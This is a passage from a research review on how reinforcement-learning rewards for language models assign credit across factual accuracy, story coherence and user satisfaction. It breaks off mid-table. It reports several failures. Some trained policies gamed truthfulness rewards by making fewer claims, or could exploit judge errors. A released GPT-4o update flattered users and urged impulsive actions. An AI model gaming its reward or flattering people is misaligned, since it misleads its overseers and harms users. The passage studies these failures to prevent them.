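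In their method, the checker quotes the smallest wrong part of each unsupported claim. The method then finds that quotation in the response, ignoring differences in formatting, spacing or punctuation if necessary, and identifies the matching tokens. In the false claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", only the tokens of "11.4%" count as wrong. Asking for the quotations added 3% to the checking time, or an estimated 1% to the time for a whole training step.

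If a response has N⁻ wrong tokens and N⁺ tokens in supported claims, the advantages are:

- −1 for each wrong token
- N⁻/N⁺ for each token in a supported claim
- 0 for every other token

If a response has 3 wrong tokens and 60 tokens in supported claims, each of the 60 gets +0.05, which balances the total penalty of 3. If no tokens are wrong, every token gets 0. If no claim is supported, the response gets only penalties.

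Unlike GRPO, BALTO can give tokens in the same response different advantages, but these add up to zero for nearly every response, so they can't rank a complete answer above an incomplete one. Every token in an error-free answer gets an advantage of zero, even if the answer omits the figure the user asked for.

Li and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, BALTO's updates are less noisy than GRPO's if the number of wrong tokens is below half the square root of the response's length in tokens. At the average error rate of 2.77%, this condition holds only for responses shorter than about 326 tokens. On one benchmark, BALTO's updates were 7 to 11 times smaller than those of response-level methods. Smaller updates are not necessarily less noisy, however, and these may be smaller partly because BALTO gives most tokens little or no credit.

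### What BALTO gained, and against what

Li and colleagues compared BALTO with FSPO and GRPO, using the same claim checker for all three. One version of GRPO used a binary reward and another used the share of supported claims. Each cell below gives, as percentages, faithfulness (the share of responses without an unsupported claim), informativeness (the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response) and the product of the two.

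| Model and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO, share of claims | FSPO | BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ConFiQA | 68.2 / 100 / 68.2 | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, RAGTruth | 40.4 / 100 / 40.4 | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, FinLLM-Eval | 34.6 / 100 / 34.6 | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 |
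| Qwen3-4B, ConFiQA | 80.3 / 100 / 80.3 | 88.0 / 92.8 / 81.7 | 95.8 / 98.5 / 94.4 | 99.0 / 96.2 / 95.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, RAGTruth | 62.2 / 100 / 62.2 | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 | 87.3 / 57.3 / 50.0 | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, FinLLM-Eval | 57.1 / 100 / 57.1 | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 | 77.4 / 42.9 / 33.2 | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 |

BALTO had the highest faithfulness in all six rows and the highest combined score of any trained model. But with Qwen3-4B, every training method had a lower combined score than the untrained model on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. BALTO scored 53.3 against the untrained model's 62.2 on RAGTruth, and 37.3 against 57.1 on FinLLM-Eval. Taken at face value, these results mean that training made the smaller model's answers worse overall.

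The definition of informativeness accounts for much of this gap. The untrained model automatically scores 100% because the test compares its responses with themselves. If it answered every question a second time, the new answer would contain fewer claims than the first about half the time, ignoring ties, so the same model would score about 50%. Its combined score would then be about 31 on RAGTruth and 29 on FinLLM-Eval, both lower than BALTO's. Ties would raise these figures somewhat.

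The measure also counts false claims as information. If a response contains ten claims and training removes the only false one without replacing it, its informativeness score falls from 1 to 0, the same score as a response with no claims. Because the count ignores which facts appear, a response padded with other facts can score 1 without answering the question.

BALTO scored 42.1% on FinLLM-Eval, against a chance level of about 50%, which suggests that the model made only slightly fewer claims than before training. With the same model, GRPO with the binary reward scored 23.3% on that benchmark and 21.3% on RAGTruth, which is much stronger evidence that the policy learned to make fewer claims.

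Another weakness is that the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, labelled the claims during training and scored faithfulness and informativeness in the tests. A policy could therefore improve its score by exploiting that model's errors. In a check on 90 responses, human annotators agreed with 81.3% of the model's "unsupported" labels.

A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared BALTO's answers with those of the other trained models on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. The other model won less than half of the comparisons in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was FinLLM-Eval with Qwen3-4B, where GRPO with the share-of-claims reward won 57.7%. Ties did not count as wins for the other model, so BALTO did not necessarily win more often where the other model's win rate was slightly below 50%. A comparison with the untrained model would be the best way to settle whether training harmed the 4-billion-parameter model,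 but Li and colleagues don't report one.

Two tests don't use a model as judge. On ConFiQA, where a rule checks the final answer, BALTO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy score from 70.6% to 80.2%, while FSPO lowered it to 66.4%. On MT-RAG, a benchmark with reference answers, BALTO's answers contained 47.4% of the words in the reference, compared with 44.7% before training and 44.4% with GRPO. The MT-RAG result is modest evidence that BALTO did not simply remove useful content.

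All of these benchmarks measure faithfulness to supplied documents rather than truth. ConFiQA supplies passages that contradict real-world facts and counts the passage's version as correct, so a policy that scores well on it has learned to follow its documents even when they are false.

### Why the balance of credit matters

Variants of BALTO show how sensitive the result is to the size and placement of credit. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval.

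| Variant | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| No credit for supported claims | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Fixed credit of +0.3 | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| Fixed credit of +1 | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| 20% of wrong tokens unmarked | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| 20% of supported tokens marked wrong | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

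Fixed positive credit led to more claims and more errors. If each supported token earns +1 and each wrong one −1, a response with 60 supported tokens and 3 wrong ones gets 60 points of credit against 3 of penalty, and every further true claim adds more credit. With only penalties, the policy made fewer claims, and those claims were less faithful than BALTO's.

Li and colleagues also use the fixed credits as a proxy for RLFH, an earlier method that they describe but did not run directly. RLFH splits a response into statements, judges how truthful and informative each one is, and turns these judgments into token rewards for PPO. The experiment tests only fixed rewards within GRPO, so it does not evaluate RLFH as a whole.

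Penalising an entire false claim worked much worse than penalising only its wrong words. A claim such as "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" may have only one wrong figure, and penalising all of it also discourages the model from mentioning revenue or the year. This is one of the clearest results in favour of word-level credit, because the checker and the training method were the same in both cases.

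Li and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that marking true content as wrong does more damage than missing an error. However, the two tests introduce very different numbers of labelling mistakes. With 60 supported tokens and 3 wrong ones, mislabelling 20% of the supported tokens adds 12 undeserved penalties, while missing 20% of the wrong tokens removes fewer than one deserved penalty on average. The experiment shows that adding many undeserved penalties is harmful, but not that each one does more damage than a missed error.

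### Rewards for what an answer should contain

A reward can penalise omissions only if it is based on a checklist of what the answer should include. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, KLCF, that builds this checklist from answers the model gives before RL training. The model answers each question eight times, and a checker compares the claims in these answers with Wikipedia. The checklist consists of the supported claims, minus duplicates and minor details.

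During training, a model marks each item on the checklist as stated correctly, contradicted or missing. Recall is the share of all items that the response states correctly. Precision is the share stated correctly among the items that are not missing. For example, a response that gets 8 of 20 items right, contradicts 2 and omits 10 has a recall of 0.4 and a precision of 0.8. A cautious response that gets 2 items right and omits the rest has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1.

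The checklist can't cover every claim a response might make, so a separate reward model estimates whether each claim is true. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different combinations of these rewards. The figures below are for LongWiki, a set of questions that call for long answers, except the win rate against the untrained model, which is from the LongFact benchmark. Recall is the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32.

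| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.435 | 0.661 | |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Both | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |

Training with the truthfulness reward alone very clearly led the model to exploit the reward by saying less. Precision rose by 29 points, but recall fell by about the same amount, and the judge preferred the untrained model's answers. Training with the checklist alone preserved recall but slightly lowered precision. Using both improved precision and recall.

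A checklist may not be much better than a simple count, though. In another comparison, which started from a model trained on reasoning examples, KLCF reached a precision of 0.597 and a recall of 0.663 on LongWiki, while a reward for precision plus the number of claims reached 0.568 and 0.616. Because KLCF needed no searches during training, calculating its rewards took 127 seconds per step, compared with 1,056 for a standard fact-checking method. KLCF first required about 20 hours of preparation.

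KLCF can detect an omission only if the missing fact appears in at least one of the untrained model's eight answers and Wikipedia supports it. If none of those answers included how long to boil the egg, the checklist would not include the time, and leaving it out would not lower the reward.

Rubrics avoid this dependence on the untrained model. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, list the points a good answer to each question should cover. A third model merged the lists into a rubric of up to 25 required and optional points, and a judge marked each point as covered or missing.

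An answer's coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points it covers. Optional points can add at most 0.2, and they count only if the answer covers every required point. With four required points, an answer that covers three gets 0.6, while one that covers all four and half of the optional points gets 0.9. If the egg question's rubric requires only the number of minutes, the four true sentences get 0 and "About six minutes" gets 0.8.

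Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with several combinations of this score and a binary reward for answers with no unsupported sentences. Averaged over four benchmarks, the binary reward alone cut coverage from 0.459 to 0.334. But about 70% of that drop came from biographies written without documents, where coverage collapsed under every reward, even when coverage was the only thing rewarded. The comparison is clearer on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that supplies a document with each question. The figures are averages of two judges' scores.

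| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage score | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44% | 0.60 | 9.5 |
| Support only | 81% | 0.43 | 4.6 |
| Support, detail and preference | 71% | 0.55 | 8.9 |
| Support and coverage | 61% | 0.72 | 13.8 |
| Support, coverage and preference | 58% | 0.75 | 15.4 |
| Coverage only | 25% | 0.85 | 28.4 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers and halved the number of factual sentences. Adding rewards for detail and a judge's preference, as Chen and colleagues do, brought that number almost back to its old level, but the answers still covered fewer of the required points than the untrained model's did. The experiment used the binary measure of support in place of precision, so it does not directly test Chen and colleagues' reward.

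Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite problem, with only a quarter of answers fully supported. Combining the rewards improved both measures over the untrained model. Some of the drop in full support compared with the support-only reward is expected, because the answers had three times as many factual sentences and a single unsupported sentence is enough to fail an answer.

The trade-off was much milder with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When the reward weighted support and coverage equally, the share of fully supported answers on FACTS Grounding rose from 37% to 78%, and the coverage score rose from 0.62 to 0.73. In early runs that rewarded only support, this model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

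Wang and colleagues used the same kind of rubric for training and testing, so higher coverage scores partly reflect that the policy learned to satisfy such rubrics. A test on creative writing, where factual support hardly matters, avoids this problem because GPT-4.1 compared whole texts with those of a fixed rival model. Qwen3-4B won 21% of these comparisons before training. Training on support alone, which punished unsupported statements, lowered its win rate to 11%, while training on support, coverage and preference raised it to 29%.

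### Which rewards can detect an omission

The methods differ less in how finely they locate errors than in whether they compare the answer with anything it should have contained.

| Reward | What the reward judges | Can it detect an omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Binary support | All claims together | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Claims, and the whole answer | Only if it changes the judge's preference |
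| FSPO | Sentences, and the final answer | Only if the final answer is missing |
| RLFH | Statements in the response | Not from verdicts on those statements |
| BALTO | Words within claims | No |
| KLCF | Claims, and a checklist | Yes, if the fact is on the checklist |
| Rubric coverage | Sentences, and key points | Yes, if the point is in the rubric |

Local rewards worked well for false statements because a checker can locate the error in the text. Every experiment that reliably improved completeness used a judgement of the whole answer. Relevance falls between these cases. A scorer can mark a single sentence as irrelevant, but Wu and colleagues' relevance model did so only with the full answer as input.

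None of the experiments on long answers combined word-level penalties for errors with a response-level reward for coverage. FSPO comes closest, since it uses both verdicts on individual sentences and a check of the final answer. Simply adding the two rewards would recreate the problem in the egg example, where GRPO penalises true sentences because the answer omits something. Placing the coverage penalty on the end token would avoid this.

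## Training experiments on coherence and narrative consistency

To judge coherence, a scorer has to compare parts of a text with each other, rather than with outside evidence as a fact-checker does. The passages that conflict may be one sentence or 90,000 words apart. Most of the training experiments use fiction, because the facts in a long story have to stay consistent and can't be checked against outside sources.

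### What counts as coherent

Researchers use "coherence" for at least three qualities. Local flow is how naturally each sentence follows the one before it, so a scorer needs to see only neighbouring sentences. Consistency is the absence of contradictions with anything earlier in the text. Resolution is whether the story completes its plot lines. An abandoned plot line, like any omission, has no location in the text.

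In *When Stories Evolve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) count a passage as inconsistent only if it meets three conditions:

- the story has already established a fact, either explicitly or by unavoidable implication
- the passage establishes a conflicting claim about the same thing at the same time
- nothing in the passage explains the change

A story is inconsistent if a museum is open every day in one chapter and closed on Mondays in a later one, unless the later chapter mentions new winter hours. Repetition, implausibility and missing information don't count as inconsistencies.

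Readers fill gaps in a story differently, so the word "unavoidable" matters. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) had three annotators rate very short stories. In one, a man goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, and looks for something else he could afford. One annotator called this impossible, since he had no money. Another assumed he had left behind only the large sum for the bicycle. Across 200 stories, the correlation between each annotator's ratings and the median of the other two averaged only 0.24 for logic, compared with 0.46 for whether the events connected.

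Under the stricter definition, the majority vote of three judge models matched human labels 85.7% of the time on 120 stories. That may be accurate enough to compare systems, but a policy trained against such judges would have many errors to exploit.

A story can also avoid contradictions by hardly developing, so Chen and colleagues measure "richness" separately, counting new events, changes in characters and additions to the world. When they used one or more separate models for the other characters, instead of leaving every decision to the narrator, richness rose by 9 to 15 points in the stronger models and consistency fell by about 3 points, so a reward for consistency alone would favour the less rich stories.

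### Early rewards and what replaced them

Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, trained a reward model on the order of sentences, reasoning that a model that can recognise the right order has learned something about how a text should develop. A generator trained with this reward wrote more coherent and less repetitive text than generators trained only to predict the next word or trained by reinforcement learning on the usual automatic scores.

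*Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation* (2018) used one scorer for cohesion between neighbouring sentences and another for the coherence of a passage, and tuned a generator with each. In an example from a hotel review, most sentences have their own cohesion reward, while the continuation has a single coherence reward.

One of the usual automatic scores was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. Its simplest form, ROUGE-1, ignores word order, so "The museum is closed on Mondays" scores the same as those six words shuffled. ROUGE-L considers order but still compares words rather than meaning.

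In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained a summariser with ROUGE as the reward. It got the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores of their models, but when five people rated each of 100 summaries, they found its summaries the least readable. A model trained on a mixture of the ROUGE reward and ordinary next-word prediction got the best ratings for readability and relevance.

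ROUGE is a response-level reward, so scoring the finished text did not protect its readability. A training signal at every word helped by keeping the model close to the way people write. *Answers Unite!* (2019) also explains the failure this way, and suggests that a system trained on ROUGE may lose what its language model had learned. The paper replaced the reward with a learned metric that gave ROUGE-L less weight, and human raters found the resulting summaries significantly more relevant.

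Similarity to a reference is an even worse measure of quality for stories, because a good ending can share almost no words with the reference ending. Recent systems mostly use a language model to judge quality instead.

### A judge that reasons before it chooses

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to compare two continuations of a story. The judge reads the character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of the next part. It then writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence, originality and consistency of character before choosing one continuation.

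Li and colleagues started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared without giving reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the missing analyses. The researchers kept about 1,400 pairs for which Gemini's choice matched the screenwriters' and stayed the same when the order of the stories was swapped. They trained the judge to imitate these analyses, then trained it with GRPO on the remaining pairs and on other pairs on which several strong models agreed. The reward was +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one.

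On 500 new pairs, the 32-billion-parameter judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An ordinary reward model of the same size, which gives a score without any analysis, agreed 54.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The method turns these comparisons into rewards for training a story writer. The policy generates a group of stories for one prompt, and the method picks one at random as the reference. Each other story gets +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. This measure is rough because, if the reference is the best story in the group, the second-best gets the same −1 as the worst.

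The policy was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training on fiction. People compared its stories with those of other systems on 300 prompts:

| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| GRPO with an ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The full system also adjusts the size of the rewards according to the model's confidence, which could explain some of the gain over ordinary GRPO. When Li and colleagues kept that adjustment and changed only the judge, people still preferred the stories from the model trained with the reasoning judge 62.7% of the time. Judging whole stories more accurately therefore improved the model's writing, without separate rewards for smaller parts of each story.

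Li and colleagues describe collecting separate ratings for coherence, creativity and engagement but report only overall preferences, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was in coherence. The training stories were also excerpts of up to 2,000 characters, which leaves little room for contradictions between distant passages.

*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) applies a similar approach to much longer texts, without example answers written by people or other models. Its response-level reward combines separate scores for length, writing quality and formatting. The trained model beat models trained on examples and leading reasoning models on two writing benchmarks and in human evaluation. The paper lists loss of coherence among the problems it addresses, but here too, a gain in overall quality does not show whether coherence improved.

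### A reward for the shape of a plot

Liu and colleagues reward one aspect of coherence directly. They use the literary scholar Tzvetan Todorov's theory that a complete narrative moves through five stages: a stable situation, a disruption, recognition of the disruption, an attempt to repair it, and a new stable situation. A story without a disruption scores 1. Any other story scores one more than its number of recognisable stages, up to 5, so it can omit one other stage and still get full marks.

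The task is to rewrite the ending of a five-sentence story after one event has changed. In one example, a student flies to Paris and enjoys the museums. In the changed version, her plane crashes and everyone on board dies. A Llama model trained to imitate human endings kept the original sightseeing ending, which contradicts the crash even though each of its sentences would be fine in a different story.

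Liu and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, generating 16 endings for each prompt. They used the stage score from Selene, an 8-billion-parameter judge, as the reward and penalized endings more than three times the original length. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, then rated 1,871 test stories from 1 to 3 on three criteria. "Logical" means free of contradictions, "connected" means every event has a causal or contextual link to the rest, and "complete" means no key stage of the original plot is missing. The last column shows the average of each story's lowest score.

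| Model | Training | Logical | Connected | Complete | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 2.74 | 2.39 | 2.53 | 2.08 |
| | Imitation | 2.32 | 2.50 | 2.93 | 2.26 |
| | Stage reward | 2.79 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 2.43 | 2.13 | 2.76 | 1.94 |
| | Imitation | 2.40 | 2.53 | 2.93 | 2.32 |
| | Stage reward | 2.78 | 2.89 | 2.71 | 2.52 |
| Olmo 3 7B | None | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.40 | 2.22 |
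| | Imitation | 2.30 | 2.44 | 2.91 | 2.21 |
| | Stage reward | 2.79 | 2.89 | 2.60 | 2.43 |
| Human endings | | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.81 |

The stage reward produced the best overall result for every model. It greatly improved Qwen's score for avoiding contradictions but barely improved the scores of Llama and Olmo, which had started higher. A reward for plot structure mainly taught Llama and Qwen to connect events.

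Imitation, by contrast, produced the most complete plots but made Llama and Olmo contradict themselves more often, because a copied ending contains all the right stages even when they no longer make sense.

In a blind test on 50 prompts, one annotator preferred the stories from the Llama model trained with the stage reward to those from the imitation model 72% of the time. The annotator was one of the paper's authors, and the stories were only five sentences long. The imitation model had the higher stage score on these prompts, 4.82 against 4.58, so the annotator wasn't simply choosing the story with more stages.

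Liu and colleagues also tried a reward for overall quality, which did worse than the stage reward with all three models. But that reward came from a different judge model, so the comparison doesn't show that a narrower criterion is better in itself.

### Rewarding one chapter at a time

One reward per response is very sparse for a whole novel. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) bases its reward on the next chapter of a real book. According to *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a reasoning model reads information about the story so far and plans the next chapter. A separate story-writing model then calculates how probable the real chapter is with and without the plan, and the reward depends on how much the plan raises that probability.

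Suppose a character lost her passport three chapters ago and the real next chapter takes place at an embassy. A plan that sends her there makes the words of that chapter more likely, while a plan that puts her on an international flight probably makes them less likely. The reward can therefore penalise a conflict with earlier events without a judge looking for it. The calculation adds up probabilities for each token of the real chapter, but it gives the plan a single reward.

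Gurung and Lapata trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO, and expert judges strongly preferred the resulting stories to those of the baselines. But the reward depends on what one author wrote, so an equally coherent plan that takes the plot in a different direction gets little credit.

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, reward newly written chapters instead. Their system, NSTAgent, keeps a structured record of the story, which they call its state. The record describes each character's current situation, lists past events, and lists promises to the reader that are not yet fulfilled, such as an unexplained clue. The model updates the record after writing each chapter.

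Most of the paper uses this system without any training. In an additional experiment, Wan and Chen trained Qwen3.5-4B on it with GRPO. The untrained model wrote up to nine opening chapters for each story, and the policy then wrote the next one eight times. If the chapter was within 20% of its target length and the policy completed the required steps, its reward was

R = ¼C + ¼Q + ½S

where C is the chapter's consistency with earlier chapters, Q is its writing quality and S is the accuracy of the update to the record. Judge models score each from 0 to 1. Other chapters get zero.

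The instructions cap C at 0.4 for a chapter with an explicit contradiction. With Q at 0.8 and S at 0.9, such a chapter receives a reward of 0.75. A chapter with C at 0.9 and the same Q, but a careless update that scores 0.6 on S, receives 0.725. The weights can therefore give a contradictory chapter with a careful update a higher reward than a consistent chapter with a careless one.

A good update may still be worth that much, since later chapters rely on it. GRPO credits each chapter only with its own reward, so when a contradiction appears, the earlier chapter that made it likely gets no penalty. The update score is the only part of the reward aimed at this problem.

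The number of contradictions that a judge reported per 10,000 words rose from 15.6 to 16.8 by training step 16, but had fallen to 12.1 by step 48. Writing quality rose from 4.8 to 5.2 out of 10 over the 48 steps. These results come from one training run and 20 stories of about 10,000 words, with no human evaluation and no comparison with a reward for the whole story. Wan and Chen don't claim an improvement at greater lengths.

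### Turning a distant fact into a local check

A long story's consistency can be judged in smaller steps if the scorer reads each chapter with a written record of the story so far. If chapter 13 gives a character's year of birth as 1961 and chapter 38 gives it as 1963, a scorer that sees only chapter 38 can't notice the conflict. But if the record that accompanies chapter 38 includes the earlier year, the scorer can find it by comparing two short texts. The record also lists each plot line until the story resolves it, so a reward at the end of the last chapter could penalise any that remain.

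Judge models struggle to list every error in a long text, although in theory a scorer that reads the whole story needs no such record. When a judge read complete stories by an earlier version of NSTAgent, the errors it reported per 10,000 words fell by about 40% as story length rose from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by about 40% again from 50,000 to 100,000. The judge therefore reported only about 1.8 times as many errors in a story five times as long. With such a judge, a response-level reward would barely penalise additional contradictions in a long novel.

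Wan and Chen solved this for evaluation by giving the judge the whole story but having it report only errors that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. To test the method, they inserted pairs of sentences that openly contradicted each other, up to 101,000 words apart. The judge reported all 120 pairs and categorized 119 correctly. A weaker judge had found 93% in stories of up to 20,000 words but only 53% in longer ones.

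The strong judge also wrongly reported a contradiction of the expected type for a quarter of 24 inserted pairs that were consistent. If a training system turned each report into a local penalty, it would often penalize sound sentences. Penalizing sound sentences did considerable harm in the BALTO experiments on factual accuracy.

The birth year is a real example from a system that rewrote its free-text summary after every chapter. The summary changed 1961 to "approximately 1963", and a later chapter repeated the wrong year. Wan and Chen compared a system that used such summaries with one that used their structured record, giving both the same outlines. The figures are reported contradictions per 10,000 words, and neither system was trained on the task.

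| Story length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: summary / record | GPT-5.6 Luna: summary / record |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 / 6.4 | 6.7 / 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 / 8.4 | 9.0 / 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 / 8.9 | 9.1 / 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 / 7.2 | 9.4 / 7.2 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the record made no difference in short stories but helped more as the stories got longer. Some of the benefit comes from tools that let NSTAgent search and correct earlier chapters. With DeepSeek at 20,000 words, removing the record raised the error rate from 8.4 to 9.4, while removing only the tools raised it to 9.8.

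Keeping a list of promises helped less than keeping a list of facts. In the longest stories by GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge reported almost as many abandoned plot elements with the record (1.90) as with the summary (1.94). Nearly all of the improvement came from a drop in other kinds of contradiction.

In *When Stories Evolve*, Chen and colleagues added a structured record to systems that also kept the full text of the story, and found no reliable gain in consistency. Consistency changed by +0.3 points for the stronger models (95% interval −1.3 to +2.0) and fell by 5.6 points for the Qwen models. The systems also broke down earlier, since each update to the record was another step that could fail. The two results are compatible if a record helps mainly when a model can't see the earlier text. *STORYTELLER* (2025), another system that uses prompting without training, scored 72.8 for coherence with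 its graph of characters and events and 67.8 without it, according to a GPT-4o judge.

A record can also preserve mistakes. In the story where NSTAgent did worst compared with the summary, the judge reported 15 contradictions for NSTAgent and 6 for the summary. Wan and Chen traced the problem to an error in the record. A reward that relied on such a record would penalise the policy for writing the correct fact. A safer design would use the record to find possible conflicts and then check them against the original chapters.

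### An experiment on granularity and coherence

These experiments change the judge, the criterion or the length of the text, so they can't show whether a token-level reward improves coherence more than a response-level one. *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation* comes closest to this comparison, but its sentence-level and passage-level rewards measure different qualities. Models trained with segment rewards won more comparisons of general quality, but that doesn't show whether they contradicted themselves less.

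A direct test would use one judge for every version of the reward. The judge would read each finished story, list the contradictions and quote the later passage in each. Copies of the same policy would then train on the same verdicts in different forms:

- **Whole response:** the story gets −1 for each contradiction, and every token shares the resulting advantage.
- **Local:** the passage that completes a contradiction gets −1, and each token gets credit for its own reward and all later ones.
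- **Forecast:** each token gets the change it causes in the story's expected final score.
- **Chapter:** each chapter gets −1 for every contradiction it completes, and its tokens share the resulting advantage.

The total reward for a story would be the same in the first, second and fourth versions, and would differ only by a constant for each prompt in the third. Any difference in the results would therefore come from how the training assigns credit. For instance, the local version would not penalise the sentences after a contradiction, whereas the whole-response version would penalise them along with the rest.

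The experiment needs long stories. Among the stronger models in *When Stories Evolve*, 56.1% of the inconsistent stories had their first contradiction after step 10 of 20, so a test that stopped halfway would have missed them. The experiment also needs many stories, because Wan and Chen treat differences below about 0.7 errors per 10,000 words as noise even with 100 stories per system. Each version should have several training runs and the same computing budget.

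A different judge and human readers would count the remaining contradictions. They would also rate flow, resolution and richness, because a policy could avoid contradictions by writing stories in which nothing happens. The most informative result would be how the number of contradictions varies with the distance between the conflicting passages. If local rewards removed only conflicts between nearby sentences, they would be improving flow more than global coherence. If they also removed conflicts between distant chapters, the main requirement would be a judge with access to the whole text, and the reward could apply to as little as a single phrase.

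## User satisfaction: evidence from deployed assistants and simulated users

User satisfaction is harder to trace to particular tokens than a contradiction or a false date, because it is the user's own judgement and may form late. Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy may like the advice but be annoyed when the television arrives without a feature they needed. A user who praises the chatbot's last message may also be responding to something it wrote five turns earlier.

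Most of the evidence concerns ratings of a single turn in a conversation. Such a rating covers a whole response, but it is still a local reward if the aim is a conversation that serves the user. None of the experiments described here rewarded individual tokens, but they show what happens when a reward covers too little of what people care about.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

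OpenAI published two explanations within days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of the assistant develops. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

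This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report a confirming experiment, such as training the same update without the thumbs reward to see whether the flattery disappeared. OpenAI also did not describe the primary signal or give the weights of the rewards. Memory may also have contributed, since the company had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

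How OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy is better documented than what caused it. The update did well in automatic evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and no evaluation before launch measured it. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Its A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Such tests are a poor check on a model trained to earn thumbs-ups, because any behaviour that earns undeserved approval in training also earns it in the test.

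OpenAI then promised to treat faults such as deception, hallucination and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good. It also promised evaluations for sycophancy, more weight on hands-on testing and an optional trial phase for volunteers. In its first account, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but it did not say how it would measure that satisfaction.

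The episode shows that scoring a complete response is not enough when the score comes from a quick reaction. It is not evidence against token-level rewards in particular, because OpenAI describes rating whole responses.

### Training an assistant to earn hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) used the hearts that people can leave on responses from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one response in a thousand gets one. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. New users who left hearts on a 10 percentage point larger share of their first-day responses had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The hearts may not explain the difference, since people who already like the assistant may both leave hearts and come back.

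A reward model learned to predict whether a user would give a response a heart, using a million responses that each came with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the assistant, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so training a policy on it alone would have done little to encourage accuracy.

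Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They kept the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses with "bye" |
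|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
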